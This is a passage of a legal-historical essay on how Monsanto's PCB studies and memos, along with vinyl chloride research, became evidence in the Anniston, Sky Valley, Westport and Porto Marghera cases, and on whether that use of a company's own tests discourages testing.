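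A much larger study settled most of the argument about rats. General Electric, which had used PCBs in its electrical equipment for decades, began it in 1993. Mayes, McConnell and colleagues (1998), in *Comparative Carcinogenicity in Sprague-Dawley Rats of the Polychlorinated Biphenyl Mixtures*, compared Aroclors 1016, 1242, 1254 and 1260 over two years at 25 to 200 ppm. All four increased liver tumours in females, and Aroclor 1254 had the strongest effect. Only Aroclor 1260 had a clear effect in males. The treated females also had fewer breast tumours than the controls.

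### The fraud at Industrial Bio-Test

In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration, noticed that a long IBT rat study of the arthritis drug Naprosyn looked suspiciously clean. Inspectors at the laboratory found invented data, records of tests that nobody had done, and rats recorded as dead but listed as alive in later entries. Staff called one animal room "the Swamp" because its faulty watering system drenched the cages. Many rats there died, and some decomposed before anyone examined them. Regulators audited IBT's other studies and rejected roughly seven in ten.

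In October 1983 a federal jury in Chicago convicted three former IBT managers, Moreno Keplinger, Paul Wright and James Plank, of fraud. The judge had already declared a mistrial for Calandra, who was ill. The charges concerned Naprosyn, two pesticides, and TCC, a germ-killer that Monsanto sold for use in soap, but not PCBs. The same three managers had approved the Aroclor 1254 report in November 1971. Wright had moved from Monsanto to IBT earlier that year, and he returned to Monsanto in 1972 as a manager of toxicology.

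Prosecutors did not charge Monsanto, which could describe itself as a victim that had paid for worthless tests. Wright's career makes that description harder to accept, because he knew from working at IBT how it operated, and he was at Monsanto when Levinskas complained about the numbering. A plaintiff could use his knowledge to argue that Monsanto should have checked IBT's results, though it does not show that he told anyone at Monsanto about the fraud.

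The convictions leave IBT's studies almost useless as proof that PCBs were safe. The studies are also weak evidence of causation, because nobody can be sure that the rats ate what IBT reported. Kimbrough's study and General Electric's are far better evidence of that. IBT's reports keep most of their value as evidence of notice, because they need not be accurate to show what Monsanto was told. Their unfavourable findings may also be more believable than their favourable ones. IBT's managers had played down damage to the rats' testicles in the soap study, and a laboratory inclined to spare its customers bad news had little reason to invent liver injury or hepatomas.

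The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classed PCBs as probably carcinogenic to humans in 1987. In 2013 it moved them to Group 1, carcinogenic to humans, which also includes vinyl chloride. IARC found sufficient evidence that PCBs cause cancer in animals. It rated the human evidence sufficient for melanoma, a skin cancer, and limited for breast cancer and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. It did not list even limited human evidence for liver cancer, the disease PCBs most clearly caused in rats.

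## How did Monsanto's tests and memos become evidence at trial?

Judges normally keep out-of-court statements, such as company memos, from a jury as hearsay. But plaintiffs may use a company's own statements against it, including many that employees made in the course of their work. Lawyers suing Monsanto could therefore obtain its files in discovery and show jurors what its medical director wrote in 1955. They needed such papers as well as the animal studies because the studies show what happened to the rats, and jurors also want to know how the people who read the results reacted.

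### The papers besides the studies

Plaintiffs can pair the 1955 letter, in which Emmet Kelly called Aroclors toxic and worried about a lawsuit, with the history of Monsanto's warning labels, which Judge Janet Chung recounted for the Washington Court of Appeals in *Erickson v. Pharmacia* (2024). By 1943 Monsanto had agreed with the US Public Health Service to state on its bills of sale that anything made with PCBs must carry a warning against touching it repeatedly or breathing its fumes and dust. By 1952 Monsanto had removed that wording because its customers would not have liked having to label their own products this way.

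The next important papers date from 1969, three years after Swedish scientists found PCBs in wildlife. That September, Monsanto set up a committee to decide how to respond. Its stated aims were to protect Aroclor sales and profits, to allow new uses, and to protect the company's image as a business that recognised its responsibility to control contamination. Plaintiffs quote the aim of protecting sales and profits, though Monsanto can quote the reference to its responsibility.

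An abatement plan followed that autumn. Its writers accepted that PCBs persisted in the environment and warned that lawsuits were possible, because Monsanto had not officially told all its customers about the known effects or described them on its labels. Chung, whose account is more favourable to the company, wrote that the plan included warning customers, ending production of the more heavily chlorinated PCBs, and buying back millions of pounds for incineration.

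In early 1972 Monsanto made its remaining customers, mostly electrical manufacturers, sign indemnity agreements. The customers promised to defend Monsanto and pay its liabilities if anyone sued over the PCBs they had bought, including for harm to people, wildlife, food or the environment. A jury could take the agreements as proof that Monsanto expected such harm. But customers almost certainly learned of a danger when they signed, so the agreements also support Monsanto's claim that its industrial customers were informed.

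### Anniston

Monsanto made PCBs in Anniston, Alabama, from 1935 to 1971, and waste from the plant ran into creeks on the west side of town. About 3,500 residents sued in *Abernathy v. Monsanto*, which went to trial in nearby Gadsden in January 2002.

The residents were Monsanto's neighbours and had bought nothing from it, so the company could not argue that an informed customer should have warned them. The main question was how much Monsanto had known about its own waste. The residents' lawyers had company papers recording that in 1966 a biologist working for Monsanto lowered 25 bluegills into a creek that received the plant's waste, and all of them were dead within four minutes. The papers also showed that in 1969 the company learned of fish in another creek with PCB levels thousands of times the legal limit.

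On 22 February 2002 the jury found Monsanto and Solutia, its former chemical division, liable on all six claims: negligence, wantonness, suppression of the truth, nuisance, trespass and outrage. Outrage is hard to prove because Alabama requires conduct beyond all possible bounds of decency. Suppression was easier for these residents to prove than fraud had been for Claude Taylor's family in Massachusetts, who had to find a false statement and show which company had written it. Alabama law treats silence as fraud when the circumstances oblige a company to speak, so the residents could rely on what Monsanto had not told them.

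The court was still deciding individual damages in August 2003, when the companies agreed to pay about $700 million to settle this case and a federal one. The two cases covered more than 20,000 people, so the settlement averaged no more than about $35,000 each before lawyers' fees. Because of the settlement, no appeal court ruled on whether the papers justified the verdict.

### The Sky Valley teachers

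Sky Valley Education Center is a public school in Monroe, Washington. In 2011 the school district moved it into buildings constructed in 1967 and 1968, when builders commonly used caulk containing PCBs. About 95 per cent of the fluorescent lights had PCBs in their ballasts, the devices that start a light and steady its current. The district had known since 2000 that the ballasts could be hazardous. In 2007 it received a report that these buildings were in worse condition than those of any other school it ran.

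Teachers and pupils soon complained of headaches, rashes, blurred vision and poor memory. Three teachers, Kerry Erickson, Michelle Leahy and Joyce Marquardt, worked there between 2011 and 2016, retired because of their health and sued in May 2018. By the trial in June 2021, the only defendant left was Pharmacia, the legal successor to the Monsanto that had made the PCBs.

After about seven weeks of evidence, the jury found for the teachers on all four claims: defective design, defective construction, failure to warn at the time of sale, and failure to warn afterwards. It awarded compensation of $15 million to Erickson, $17 million to Marquardt and $18 million to Leahy, plus $45 million each in punitive damages. HeraldNet's *Court overturns $185M verdict for Monsanto PCBs at Monroe school* reports that the teachers' lawyers had asked for at least $10 million each in compensation and three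 times as much in punitive damages. Each teacher received more than both minimums, although total punitive damages were 2.7 times total compensation rather than three times.

### One letter, three uses

Kelly's 1955 letter shows how a single document can help at several points in a case like this.

A plaintiff would first use Kelly's memo to prove foreseeability, since Monsanto's own medical director expected that someone exposed to Aroclors might fall ill and blame the product. The defence would reply that Kelly was thinking of liver disease, probably in workers, and could not have foreseen teachers breathing traces of PCBs from old lights half a century later.

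The letter can also support the failure-to-warn claim, but it does not show what Monsanto told its customers, so it needs other evidence, such as the history of the label. Monsanto had agreed to a warning by 1943 and dropped it by 1952, and three years later its medical director wrote that the product was toxic. Because the company had already used a warning, it would find it hard to argue that one was impractical.

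Punitive damages require proof of the company's state of mind. Under Missouri law, which governed this part of the case, the jury had to find "complete indifference to or conscious disregard for the safety of others". Kelly's letter helps the plaintiffs because he wrote it at least eleven years before work on the school began, and because he was more worried about a lawsuit than about where the safe limit lay. The defence can fairly reply that Monsanto was paying the Kettering Laboratory to test Aroclors on animals at about the same time, which is not what an indifferent company would do.

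The date of a document matters even more for punitive damages than for liability. Chief Justice Debra Stephens (2025), in *Erickson v. Pharmacia*, quoted the trial judge's jury instruction, which gave three grounds for punitive damages. Different documents help prove each one.

| Claim | What the jury had to find for punitive damages | Useful Monsanto papers |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Monsanto knew of the defect and danger when it sold the PCBs, and so showed indifference or conscious disregard | Those written before the sale, such as the 1937 memo and the 1955 letter |
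| Failure to warn at sale | Monsanto knew of the danger when it sold the PCBs, and so showed indifference or conscious disregard | The same papers, with the dropped label |
| Failure to warn after sale | Monsanto's conduct showed indifference or conscious disregard | Later papers too, such as the 1969 plan and the 1972 agreements |

If the PCBs in the school dated from its construction, Monsanto had sold them by 1968. The 1969 committee papers and the 1975 letters about tumours in rats could prove what Monsanto knew at the time of sale only where they described earlier events. They are much more useful for the claim that Monsanto should have warned people after the sale.

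The Court of Appeals had ordered the jury to reconsider punitive damages because Missouri does not clearly recognise a duty to warn after a sale. The verdict form had asked only whether to award each teacher punitive damages, so nobody could tell whether the jurors had relied on a failure to warn after the sale. Stephens answered that Washington law decided whether Monsanto was liable and Missouri law decided only whether its conduct was bad enough to punish. The awards could therefore stand whichever claim the jurors had in mind. Her reasoning also meant that the later papers, as evidence of what Monsanto knew, could still be used as grounds for punishment.

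Stephens's opinion is much weaker authority on whether Monsanto had the knowledge that the jury attributed to it. Pharmacia had disputed the evidence for liability in the Court of Appeals, but Stephens noted that no one had challenged its sufficiency in her court. Her short history of the company's knowledge is also imprecise in places. She wrote that Monsanto's own testing had confirmed in the 1930s that PCBs could cause systemic harm through vapour or skin contact. But the rat experiments of that decade took place at Harvard, and the harm that Monsanto's staff acknowledged in 1937 came from breathing hot vapour or swallowing Aroclor.

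### How much the teachers breathed

Monsanto's papers could not show how much PCB was in the air at Sky Valley, and the school did not measure it until 2016, after workers had begun removing the ballasts. The teachers relied on Kevin Coghlan, an industrial hygienist (a specialist in measuring workplace hazards), who estimated the earlier levels in three ways.

One method used pieces of old carpet to estimate the PCBs that had been in the school's air. In a laboratory study for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), researchers had exposed carpet to air with a known amount of PCBs and measured how much it absorbed. The concentration in the carpet divided by the concentration in the air is called the partition coefficient. Coghlan measured the PCBs in the school's carpet and divided by this coefficient. If it were 100, for example, carpet with 50 units of PCBs would imply air with half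 a unit.

Another method used six New York schools where the EPA had measured the air before and after a clean-up. If cleaning had left a fifth of the PCBs in the air at those schools, a reading taken at Sky Valley after the repairs would be taken as a fifth of the earlier level. The third method, which Pharmacia did not dispute on appeal, compared Sky Valley directly with the New York schools.

Coghlan admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody had used carpet this way before. A former teacher had kept the samples in her basement for more than two years. The Court of Appeals would have excluded both calculations as novel. The Supreme Court allowed them because other hygienists testified that they regularly work backwards from absorbed chemicals. It left the jury to decide how much weight to give the estimates.

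Pharmacia had a stronger objection than the Supreme Court recognised. The laboratory carpets spent only 240 hours in contaminated air and might have absorbed more with time. In a 507-hour test, one of the two carpets held roughly twice as much. Stephens wrote that a longer test would probably have raised Coghlan's estimates, but by her own description of his arithmetic, it would have lowered them. He divided by the amount in the laboratory carpet, so doubling that amount would halve the estimate. The estimates still have some value because Coghlan gave a range and had other methods, but the error favoured the teachers.

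### Why Missouri law governed the punishment

Washington courts do not award punitive damages unless a statute allows them, and the state's product liability act does not. The teachers could win punitive damages only if another state's law applied to that part of the case. Since the 1970s, Washington courts have decided separately for each disputed issue which state's law applies, choosing the state with the most significant relationship to that issue.

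Washington law plainly governed compensation, since the teachers lived and fell ill there, and neither side disagreed. For punitive damages, Stephens gave most weight to where the company had acted. Monsanto's headquarters, medical department, and sales and marketing staff were all in the St. Louis area, and the company had decided in Missouri how to design PCBs and whether to warn customers. Stephens compared the case to an earlier Washington one about a heart monitor that injured a patient during surgery. The manufacturer had discovered the defect in California and decided there not to recall the monitor or warn customers, so the court had applied California's law on punitive damages.

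Under this rule, internal papers can be evidence of which state's law applies as well as of what the company knew. A letter from the medical director at Monsanto's Missouri headquarters is evidence that the company was weighing the danger there. A company that moves its safety decisions to another state may change which state's law governs punitive damages.

The same reasoning kept the teachers' claims from being barred as too old. Washington's act has a statute of repose, which ends a seller's liability after a product's "useful safe life". The law presumes this is 12 years unless the plaintiff proves otherwise, and the teachers entered the building more than 40 years after its construction. Missouri has no such limit for defective products. According to Clark Hill's *$185 Million Verdict Stands in Product Liability Case* (2025), the court held by six votes to three that Missouri law applied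 here too. It reinstated the verdict on 30 October 2025.

Justice Sheryl Gordon McCloud's dissent is persuasive on this point. The Washington legislature's act gave consumers a right to sue and also limited how long that right lasts. The majority let the teachers use the right without applying the limit. Stephens replied that the legislature had wanted mainly to protect local retailers, and that Monsanto could not have relied on an act passed four years after it stopped making PCBs. That explains why applying Missouri law was not unfair to Monsanto, but it does not show that the legislature meant the time limit to be optional.

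Plaintiffs in later cases may find Missouri less attractive. In 2020 its legislature added requirements for punitive damages, including separate stages of trial and payment of half the award to the state. These requirements didn't apply to the teachers because they had sued in 2018.

### Monsanto's case

Monsanto's main argument is that it sold PCBs to large manufacturers that knew what they were buying. The trial record gives this some support. Chung wrote that Monsanto commissioned toxicity studies from the 1930s to the 1960s and shared the results with customers and potential customers. When scientists warned in 1966 that PCBs were accumulating in the environment, Monsanto told its major customers and supplied samples for research. At a meeting in early 1970, General Electric (GE) urged Monsanto to keep making the PCBs used in electrical equipment because GE had no comparable replacement.

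In Massachusetts, evidence that Monsanto shared its test results with customers might have ended the teachers' claim for failure to warn, as similar evidence ended the Taylor family's. But Washington's Supreme Court had already rejected the "sophisticated purchaser" defence in product cases, so the trial judge refused to put it to the jury. He also refused to instruct the jury on whether the relevant product was the capacitor or light ballast, which other companies had made, rather than the PCBs inside. Evidence that it shared the results can still help Monsanto resist punitive damages in Washington, because a company that tells its customers about a danger looks less indifferent to it.

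Monsanto also points out that it gave up most uses of PCBs before the law required it to. Accounts differ on when production ended because the company withdrew in stages. It began phasing out some uses in 1970 and stopped making PCBs at Anniston in 1971. According to Stephens, by 1972 it sold them only for electrical fluids. According to Chung, it told the government of this restriction in 1973. Monsanto announced in 1975 that it would leave the business and did so in 1977. The EPA banned manufacture in 1979, which news reports often give as the end date. So 1977 is the best date for the end of Monsanto's production, but the earlier dates are the relevant ones for a plaintiff exposed through paint or caulk.

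Voluntary withdrawal is reasonable evidence that Monsanto was not indifferent after 1970. It is much weaker evidence about the 1950s and 1960s, when Monsanto was still selling PCBs for buildings without the warning it had once agreed to. The withdrawal also did not help people in buildings that already contained PCBs. Chung noted that Monsanto gave its distributors suggested warnings to pass down the supply chain, but such warnings might never reach a school.

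Monsanto also argues that nobody has proved that PCBs caused the plaintiffs' illnesses, and some juries have agreed. Monsanto won four trials in a row over claims that PCBs in food had caused non-Hodgkin lymphoma, before a St. Louis jury awarded three plaintiffs $46.5 million in 2016. In the Sky Valley cases, one jury awarded $857 million in December 2023, which the judge later cut by about half. In January 2025 another awarded $100 million to four people and rejected the claims of eleven others in the same trial. The evidence about what the company knew was the same for all fifteen, so the verdicts probably differed because of the evidence about each person's exposure and illness. In Massachusetts, federal courts dismissed the town of Westport's suit over PCBs in school caulk without a trial.

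### Settlements since October 2025

After the ruling, Monsanto said that the court's choice of Missouri law unlawfully discriminated against out-of-state companies and violated the US Constitution. The company could have petitioned the US Supreme Court on that ground, but it asked the Washington court to reconsider and then settled with the teachers. According to Mealey's *PCB Plaintiffs* (2026), the teachers themselves recommended that the court grant the request because of the settlement. On 27 January 2026 the court amended its opinion and sent the case back to the trial court. Lawyers relying on the October opinion will have to check it against the amended one.

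States have been settling with Monsanto too. A state that sues over polluted rivers and fish doesn't have to prove that PCBs made a particular person ill, which is the weakest part of many private claims. Oregon settled for $698 million in 2022. WEMU's *Michigan, Monsanto reach settlement on PCB contamination lawsuit* (2026) reports that Michigan will receive between $108 million and $240 million, without any admission of wrongdoing. Providence Business News' *Rhode Island to receive up to $62.5M in PCB contamination settlement* (2026) puts that state's share at no less than $25 million. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi secures up to $45M settlement with Monsanto over PCB contamination* (2026) reports a smaller settlement, which covers the state's waterways and natural resources.

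The range in these figures comes largely from the 1972 indemnities. Monsanto is suing in Missouri to make General Electric and other former customers honour their promises to pay. Most of the money for Michigan and Rhode Island depends on what Monsanto recovers from separate lawsuits (Capriel, 2026, *Monsanto To Pay Mich., RI Up To $302M Over PCB Pollution*). The Kansas settlement could be worth up to $67 million, depending on Monsanto's litigation in another state (Kaminski, 2026, *Monsanto agrees to pay Kansas over forever chemical contamination*).

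Michigan, which had accused Monsanto of causing the pollution, has agreed to support Monsanto's claims against other companies. The state now has a financial interest in showing that Monsanto's customers took on the liability. Those customers have reason to use the same papers that plaintiffs used, because a buyer trying to escape an indemnity could argue that Monsanto knew more about the danger in 1972 than it disclosed.

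## How closely must an animal result match the injury that followed?

A producer that can't deny having an animal study can still argue that the study showed a different danger from the one that injured the plaintiff. The rats may have developed disease in a different organ, received a much higher dose, or swallowed a chemical that the plaintiff inhaled. Courts respond by deciding how to describe the danger the producer should have foreseen, and the outcome often depends on that description.

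### General and specific foreseeability

On the general view, a plaintiff need only show that the producer could foresee the kind of harm she suffered. A company that knew its vapour poisoned animals would be liable for poisoning a person, even if the vapour attacked an organ that nobody had thought about. On the specific view, she must show that the producer could foresee the particular harm and the way it happened.

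The best argument for the general view is that different dangers often call for the same precaution. Dow recommended a limit of 50 ppm for vinyl chloride in 1961 because of liver damage, the Michigan researchers recommended the same limit because of a bone disease, and Dow recommended it again in 1973, when it knew about the cancers. That limit might not have prevented every cancer, since some of Maltoni's animals had tumours at 50 ppm. But a producer that followed Dow's 1961 advice would have kept exposure to a tenth of the legal limit. It makes little sense to excuse a producer that ignored the advice just because the harm was worse than it expected.

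The best argument for the specific view is that almost any industrial chemical will harm some animal at some dose. If every such result counted, producers would be held to have foreseen nearly every injury, and users would learn very little from warnings that covered them all.

For vinyl chloride, the description of the harm can move the date of notice by about 15 years.

| Harm the producer had to foresee | Earliest strong evidence | Date |
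|---|---|---|
| Liver damage | Dow's animals | 1959 in private, 1961 in print |
| Cancer of any kind | Viola's rats at 30,000 ppm | May 1970 |
| Cancer at a lawful concentration | Maltoni's rats at 250 ppm | Winter of 1972–73, in private |
| Liver angiosarcoma in a worker | Goodrich's Louisville deaths | January 1974 |

A worker who left the industry in 1969 could use only the top row.

### Caulk in a Massachusetts school

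In 1969 builders in Westport, Massachusetts, used caulk containing Aroclors 1248 and 1254 in a new middle school. Monsanto had sold the Aroclors to the caulk's manufacturer as plasticisers, additives that keep a material pliable. In 2010 the town tested the building before renovating it and found PCBs in the window glazing and in the caulk around windows and doors. It spent more than $3 million on removal and monitoring, and its expert estimated that finishing the work would cost another $23.5 million.

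The town sued for these costs in 2014 and lost without a trial. The First Circuit upheld that result in December 2017, in an opinion by Judge Sandra Lynch (*Town of Westport v. Monsanto Company*, FindLaw).

No one disputed that Monsanto knew PCBs could be toxic. It sponsored 300 studies of their health effects between 1934 and 1972. From 1937, its technical bulletins warned direct customers that hot Aroclor vapour poisoned animals, as did swallowing Aroclor repeatedly.

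Because the town claimed damage to property rather than illness, it argued that Monsanto only had to foresee that PCBs would evaporate from caulk, in any amount. Lynch rejected this. PCBs are invisible and have no characteristic smell, so they damage a building only by endangering the people in it, and a harmless trace gives the owner nothing to repair. The town had to show that Monsanto should have foreseen PCBs evaporating from caulk at levels harmful to health, but it did not have to name a disease or an organ.

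The town's best evidence came from at least three experiments that Monsanto ran on latex paint between 1952 and 1955. Staff measured the air in rooms painted with latex paint containing Aroclor, at temperatures between 70 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit. The air held more than 0.15 milligrams of PCBs per cubic metre throughout the month-long study. In 1953 Monsanto's American staff recommended against using Aroclors in indoor latex paint, and its British staff later recommended similar restrictions.

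Monsanto was being cautious, because 0.15 milligrams was a tenth of the lowest concentration at which Treon's group had seen liver damage in rats. The gap in dose did not stop the company from acting on the paint results. The town's difficulty was in applying those results to caulk:

- Pharmacia's witness, Dr. Kaley, testified that mixing PCBs into a plastic material such as caulk greatly reduces their tendency to evaporate.
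- One of the town's own experts, Dr. Matson, listed ten factors that affect the rate of evaporation, including the thickness of the product and its other ingredients. They gave good reason to expect paint and caulk to behave differently.
- Another of the town's experts, Dr. Dorman, conceded that no study even suggested applying the paint results to caulk.

Matson also cited studies showing that plasticisers escape from thick sealants as well as from thin coats of paint. Lynch accepted these studies as a basis for thinking that some PCBs would leave the caulk, but not for thinking that the amount would be dangerous. Matson had written that Monsanto sold Aroclors for sealants "knowing" that they would contaminate indoor air. The trial judge excluded that statement because an expert may not testify about what a company knew.

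Lynch also reasoned that the risk could not have been foreseeable in 1969, because scientists had still not verified it in 2017. This goes too far as a statement about notice, since a report can put a company on notice even if it later proves wrong. The reasoning is sounder for constructive knowledge. Massachusetts law treats a manufacturer as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed, and the town could not show that testing caulk would have revealed harmful levels.

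Nobody had shown that caulk was safe either. Monsanto had measured how much weight caulk lost as Aroclor evaporated, but according to the town's experts, nobody studied the rate at which PCBs left caulk until the early 2000s. The missing research hurt the town's case because the town had the burden of proof. The town also accused Pharmacia of withholding two other studies during discovery. The First Circuit would not consider them because the town's lawyers had waited nearly a month after receiving them and had not raised the matter with the trial judge.

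On the general view, the town would probably have reached a jury, because Monsanto knew that Aroclor vapour was toxic and that Aroclor evaporated indoors from at least one building product. But the jury would still have needed evidence that the school's air was dangerous, and the town's experts had conceded too much on that point.

### The executives at Porto Marghera

Felice Casson, the Venetian prosecutor who accused Solvay of obstructing Viola, brought the main criminal case over vinyl chloride, about the deaths of workers at the Porto Marghera industrial complex near Venice. Montedison was the dominant company there. It employed more than 150,000 people in total in 1975, according to teaching slides from the University of Ferrara. Montedison had also helped pay for Maltoni's experiments, so it was closer to the evidence than any American producer.

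The trial court acquitted the defendants in 2001. An appeal court partly reversed the acquittals in 2004, and the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, upheld that judgment in 2006. Lawyers cite the 2006 ruling for a version of the general view, that it is enough if a defendant could have foreseen some category of harm, even an indistinct one, that should have led him to take more care. Bonon's thesis on criminal law and safety at work discusses the case among several in which Italian courts extended the foreseeability test, including one about mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, in the Fincantieri shipyards.

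If a manager only had to foresee some serious harm, the prosecution could establish fault with Dow's 1961 paper and would not need Viola or Maltoni. If the manager had to foresee cancer, fault could not begin before 1970. The date matters because the cancer appears many years after exposure, and much of the exposure that caused it probably came before 1970.

In a damages claim, the general view makes a company pay for a harm that it caused and could have reduced, but in a criminal trial it lets the state punish a person for a death that he may not have been able to imagine. A manager who thought the gas might injure some workers' livers or fingers was less blameworthy than one who knew it could kill them, even if both should have installed the same ventilation. Courts can allow for that difference in the sentence, but a conviction for causing a death is itself a serious punishment.

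### Brain damage at Sky Valley

The Sky Valley teachers claimed that PCBs had damaged their brains. The main findings in Monsanto's rats were liver and reproductive damage, which IBT reported in the 1970s, after Monsanto had sold the PCBs that were in the school.

*Respondents' Brief* (Gupta Wessler, 2022), which the teachers' lawyers filed in the Court of Appeals, describes the earlier evidence of what Monsanto knew. It gives one side's account. For example, the lawyers say that several factory workers died from inhaling PCBs in 1934, but sick workers at the time had often handled chlorinated naphthalenes too. Most of the evidence concerns general poisoning or the liver. Monsanto learned in 1944 that PCB fumes damaged animals' organs, and by 1952 its staff privately called the toxic hazard of the fumes "well established".

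The closest match to the teachers' situation was a set of rabbit tests by the US Navy, which was considering Pydraul 150, a Monsanto hydraulic fluid containing PCBs, for submarines. Applying the fluid to the skin killed every rabbit in that test, while the same amount of a fluid without PCBs killed none. Breathing a small amount over 50 days caused "definite liver damage". Early in 1957 Navy officials told Emmet Kelly, Monsanto's medical director, that the fluid was too toxic for a submarine. They feared a leak so much that they refused even a trial of a few weeks.

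The rabbits were injured in the liver, not the brain, but the route of exposure and the setting were close to those at the school, where old light ballasts leaked PCBs into rooms that people occupied all day. A warning not to use the fluid where it could leak into an enclosed space would have been the same whichever organ the Navy had examined.

Kelly had also considered exposure outside factories. In 1955 J. W. Barrett, a Monsanto scientist in London, asked for toxicity data because sales of Aroclors were growing quickly. Kelly saw no point in more testing but acknowledged that use by "householders" needed more caution than industrial use. Monsanto could therefore foresee that ordinary people might breathe PCBs indoors, though not necessarily from light fittings more than 40 years old.

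The difference in dose is a much better defence. Kevin Coghlan, the teachers' industrial hygienist, estimated the concentration of PCBs in the school's air. His carpet calculation gave the highest figure, 9,500 nanograms per cubic metre, according to Chung. The lowest concentration at which Treon's rats had liver damage was about 160 times higher, at 1.5 milligrams (1,500,000 nanograms) per cubic metre. Even the painted rooms in Monsanto's experiments had about 16 times Coghlan's highest estimate for the school.

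The type of PCB also helps the defence. Manufacturers generally used lighter PCBs, which contain less chlorine, in electrical equipment, and the teachers' lawyers blamed these for the brain damage. In Treon's experiment, the lighter mixture had done no visible harm at about 700 times Coghlan's highest estimate. A Monsanto toxicologist relying on that experiment in 1967 would have thought the air at Sky Valley was safe.

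The teachers had better evidence that the school was dangerous by modern standards. Coghlan testified that they had breathed PCBs at concentrations above NIOSH's recommended workplace limit of 1,000 nanograms per cubic meter. Stephens noted that when officials finally tested the school in 2016, they found PCBs above federal limits. But the lowest concentration at which Treon's rats had liver damage was 1,500 times the NIOSH limit, so that limit is poor evidence of what Monsanto should have foreseen when it sold the PCBs.

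The teachers relied on separate witnesses, who did not need Monsanto's files, to prove that PCBs had caused brain damage. Richard Perrillo, a neuropsychologist, tested 52 people who had spent time at the school and found an unusual level of impairment. James Dahlgren, a doctor specialising in toxicology, testified that PCBs and furans (toxic compounds also present at the school) had poisoned the teachers. He associated symptoms like theirs with 13,000 to 260,000 nanograms, above all of Coghlan's estimates, but he also cited a study linking serious illness to between one and five nanograms. Figures this far apart do little to show how much PCB it takes to damage a brain.

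The jury evidently found general evidence of toxicity sufficient, but no appeal court has decided whether it was. Chung's court did not reach the question, and nobody raised it in Stephens's court. Washington's product liability act probably helped the teachers, because in failure-to-warn claims it directs the jury to consider how likely the product was to cause the claimant's harm or similar harms. A jury can reasonably treat liver damage and brain damage from the same vapour as similar.

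Sky Valley is therefore weak authority for the general view, but the teachers in that case had evidence of illness, leaking equipment and estimated concentrations in the air, which the town of Westport lacked. With it, they could persuade a jury that the danger was real before asking whether Monsanto should have foreseen it.

### Dose, organ, species and route

Viola's study used a much higher dose than the 500 ppm limit for workers, so it could not show that workers breathing 500 ppm would get cancer. It still gave producers notice of a cancer risk, as Goodrich's fears for the American PVC industry show. The producers soon heard of tumours at 5,000 ppm too, only ten times the limit. The animal doses were closer still to what the workers who cleaned the reactors breathed.

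Maltoni found cancer in animals at 250 ppm, a concentration workers could lawfully breathe, so there was almost no difference in dose to dispute. A plaintiff who needs to prove only notice can start with Viola's 1970 result. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages needs Maltoni's, because they must prove that the producer knew it was endangering workers at their actual exposure.

The objection based on dose is stronger for PCBs than for vinyl chloride. The vinyl chloride producers knew roughly how much gas their workers were breathing and could compare it with the rats' exposure. Monsanto had no exposure figure for classrooms, and any reasonable estimate would have been far below the doses in its animal studies.

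An animal study gave manufacturers almost as much notice of a danger when the human injury appeared in a different organ. Most of Viola's tumours were in a gland that humans don't have, yet the producers took them seriously. The affected organ mattered more for linking a study to other evidence. NIOSH, for example, could have connected the liver tumours in Maltoni's rats with Dow's findings.

Producers could hardly object that the test animals differed from people, because they had ordered the tests to find out what their products might do to people. None of these cases appears to have been decided on that objection. The objection is much stronger when a plaintiff has to prove that a product caused an injury. In *General Electric v. Joiner*, a 1997 PCB case, the US Supreme Court allowed a trial judge to exclude experts who had relied on studies of infant mice given massive doses.

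The route of exposure was a weak objection where animals and people both inhaled the chemical, as with vinyl chloride. Monsanto also had difficulty raising it after 1966, when, according to Gupta Wessler, the Swedish scientists who found PCBs in wildlife called them equally harmful through the skin, in food or by inhalation. Monsanto won in Westport because of an earlier step in the route, the escape of PCBs from the product into the air. It had studied that step for latex paint at about the time that Dow, one of its customers, wanted to put Aroclors in its paints, but it never did the same study for caulk.

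## Does using a company's own tests against it discourage testing?

In the Westport case, Monsanto's own paint experiments counted against it, while the lack of a caulk study helped it win. A lawyer for another manufacturer might conclude that their client should run fewer experiments.

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts encourage exactly that by offering "immunity for ignorance" and a penalty for knowledge. Wendy Wagner is a law professor, and her argument runs as follows:

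1. People who blame a chemical for a slow disease such as cancer need scientific research showing that it can cause that disease, or they lose.
2. The manufacturer is usually the only party likely to do the research. Plaintiffs lack the time and money, and the government can test only a few chemicals a year.
3. If the manufacturer does the research and finds harm, it has given plaintiffs the evidence they lacked.
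4. A thorough testing programme earns no reliable protection. Some states reject the state-of-the-art defence, plaintiffs usually choose where to sue, and a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short.

So a manufacturer does better by not testing. Wagner accepted that no experiment can settle some questions, such as exactly how much more or less sensitive people are than rats. She objected that courts also penalize plaintiffs for the absence of studies that the manufacturer could have run but did not.

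Her argument draws on *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity* (1989) by Mary Lyndon, another legal scholar, which proposed that laws should encourage companies to produce toxicity data as well as share it. Companies have little commercial reason to produce it. Customers tend to assume that a product is safe, so a reassuring study wins few sales, while a worrying one drives customers away. Competitors selling the same chemical also benefit from a reassuring study without paying for it.

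Wagner's main evidence was a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The survey found no toxicity information for about 80 per cent of the 48,523 chemicals in commerce that the government largely left unregulated. For drugs, which companies must test before sale, the figure was 25 per cent. This difference is good evidence that companies test when the law requires it, but weaker evidence that the risk of lawsuits discourages testing, because a company might skip a study that costs millions and brings in no sales even if nobody could sue. Wagner noted that no one seemed to have measured the effect of liability on this kind of testing.

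### One company's decision

In an example with invented figures, a company sells a solvent that has a 20 per cent chance of being carcinogenic. For $3 million it can run a study that always gives the right answer. (Wagner put the cost of a cancer study at $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s.) If the study finds cancer, the company warns its customers, loses $30 million in sales and pays $20 million to people exposed before the warning. In millions of dollars, the average cost of testing is 3 + 0.2 × (30 + 20) = 13.

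If the company does not test and the solvent is harmful, more people fall ill and their claims come to $100 million. But they collect only if somebody can prove that the solvent causes their disease. If the chance of proof is 10 per cent, not testing costs the company 0.2 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $2 million on average. Not testing stays cheaper until the chance of proof reaches 65 per cent.

| Situation | Chance that victims can prove the cause | Average cost of not testing | Cheaper choice |
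|---|---|---|---|
| Common cancer, no duty to test | 10% | $2 million | Don't test |
| Very rare cancer, no duty to test | 90% | $18 million | Test |
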